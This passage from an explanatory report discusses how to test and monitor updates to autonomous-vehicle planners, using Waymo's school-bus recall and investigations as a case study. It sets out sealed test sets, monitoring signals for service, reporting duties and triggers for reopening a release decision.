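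The 36.8% is probably too high. The researchers selected test attacks on which that baseline or the published planner had failed or come close to the attacker, and they acknowledge that this biases the test against the baseline. A planner that randomly fails a scenario half the time would, without any improvement, pass half of its recorded failures on a rerun. A planner fine-tuned on the same scenes without the attacks is a fairer comparison, and it failed 40.5% of the test.

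For Boston, the assessor could divide the test junctions into a release set and a sealed set that the developer never sees. Each candidate planner runs once on the release set. Any release scenario that the developer has seen in detail then becomes training material, and new recordings from other junctions replace it. If a planner passes 99% of the release set but only 97% of 1,000 equally difficult sealed scenarios, the developer has probably fitted it to the release set.

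The sealed set should include situations that the update was not meant to affect. Li and colleagues kept one group of scenarios out of all updates for this purpose. Replaying earlier examples largely preserved Diffusion Planner's performance on the seven training groups, but its average error on the excluded group still rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that rise appeared after the first update, when the researchers also switched to a different kind of stored weights, so forgetting may not explain all of it.

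### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

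NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless car came out of a side street and stopped at a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report.

Waymo's engineers identified in October that its vehicles were illegally passing school buses, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined and called its fixes sufficient, according to Axios'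 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

The violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four in Austin after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

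Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened another into whether the recall had worked. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and the period includes the summer holidays. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

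These documents don't establish whether a learned planner was at fault. Waymo left the cause-of-defect field blank in its recall report. The August release changed prediction, which is often a learned component, but Waymo didn't say whether its prediction component was learned. The fix stops the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, which engineers could do with a coded rule or by retraining. In the January case, a person gave the wrong answer.

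The August release may not explain every violation either. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If the first was in May, it happened before the release.

The case still shows that changing one part of the software can unintentionally alter a competence, and that a release test can easily miss it. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, 12 citations in seven weeks works out to about one citation per 1,200 encounters. A test with 500 school-bus scenarios would miss a failure that rare about 65% of the time. The true violation rate was probably higher, because some violations bring no citation.

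### What to monitor in service

| Signal | Boston example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Remote-help requests and emergency stops per 1,000 miles | The rate also changes when the operator adjusts the monitor |
| Near misses | Time to collision below 1.5 seconds | A planner that blocks traffic may have very few |
| Violations | Illegal passes per school-bus encounter | The log omits buses that the car didn't recognise |
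| New scenario types | Share of this month's scenarios of a type not seen before | Depends on how finely the analyst groups scenarios |
| Drift in the ODD | Blocked lanes and work zones per 1,000 km | Monthly averages can hide a bad week |

Near misses give much earlier warning than crashes. The example fleet of 50 cars drives 35,000 miles a week. If it normally has one near miss per 1,000 miles, an alarm set at 48 near misses a week would detect a doubling of that rate within a week about 99% of the time and give a false alarm roughly one week in 50. The assessor still needs evidence that the chosen near misses are related to crashes.

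Drift can make an unchanged planner more dangerous. In the earlier failure-rate example, if blocked lanes become three times as common, the total for all listed categories rises from 105 to 155 failures per million km. The operator should therefore recount encounters regularly and recalculate the failure rate.

Monitoring also needs sources outside the vehicle, because a car that wrongly treats a school bus as having no active signals may log nothing unusual. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. A Boston operator could arrange to receive reports from the school district, the police and the bus company.

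### What the law requires operators to report

American operators must report certain crashes under a standing order from NHTSA. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order concerns crashes, so operators don't have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In the school-bus case, Waymo's field monitoring had identified an event on 22 September, but a media report prompted the federal investigation.

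A company that decides on a safety recall must file a report describing the defect and the remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, the company must describe it later in an amended report, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after the recall over flooded roads. These reporting duties don't cover most of the signals in the table. A city or assessor that wants data on near misses, violations and remote-help errors should make reporting them a condition of approval.

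### When to reopen the release decision

The operator and the assessor should agree before the first release which findings will reopen the decision, because afterwards the operator has an interest in explaining them away. For Boston, the list might be:

- a serious injury to which the planner may have contributed
- repeated failure of a required competence, even without harm
- a failure rate above the limit in the safety case
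- a new scenario type that becomes common, or a change in traffic that the tests didn't cover
- the return of a failure that an update was supposed to fix

A retrained planner needs a new decision even if none of these has happened.

The operator can reopen the decision without stopping the whole service by first removing the affected situations from the ODD. Waymo did this for flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones. Austin's request that Waymo stay off the road at school times would have been a similar temporary limit.

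The assessor also has to decide what evidence is enough to lift a restriction. Waymo began updating its cars for construction zones on 16 June 2026 and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone in November, which suggests that the update didn't cover every such layout or that a later change weakened it.

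For school buses, an assessor might require 95% confidence that the car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 15 weeks of term at 2,000 encounters a week. A fleet of 50 cars in Boston would meet far fewer buses, so most of its evidence would have to come from simulation and a test track. The school-hours restriction would stay in place until the requirement was met.
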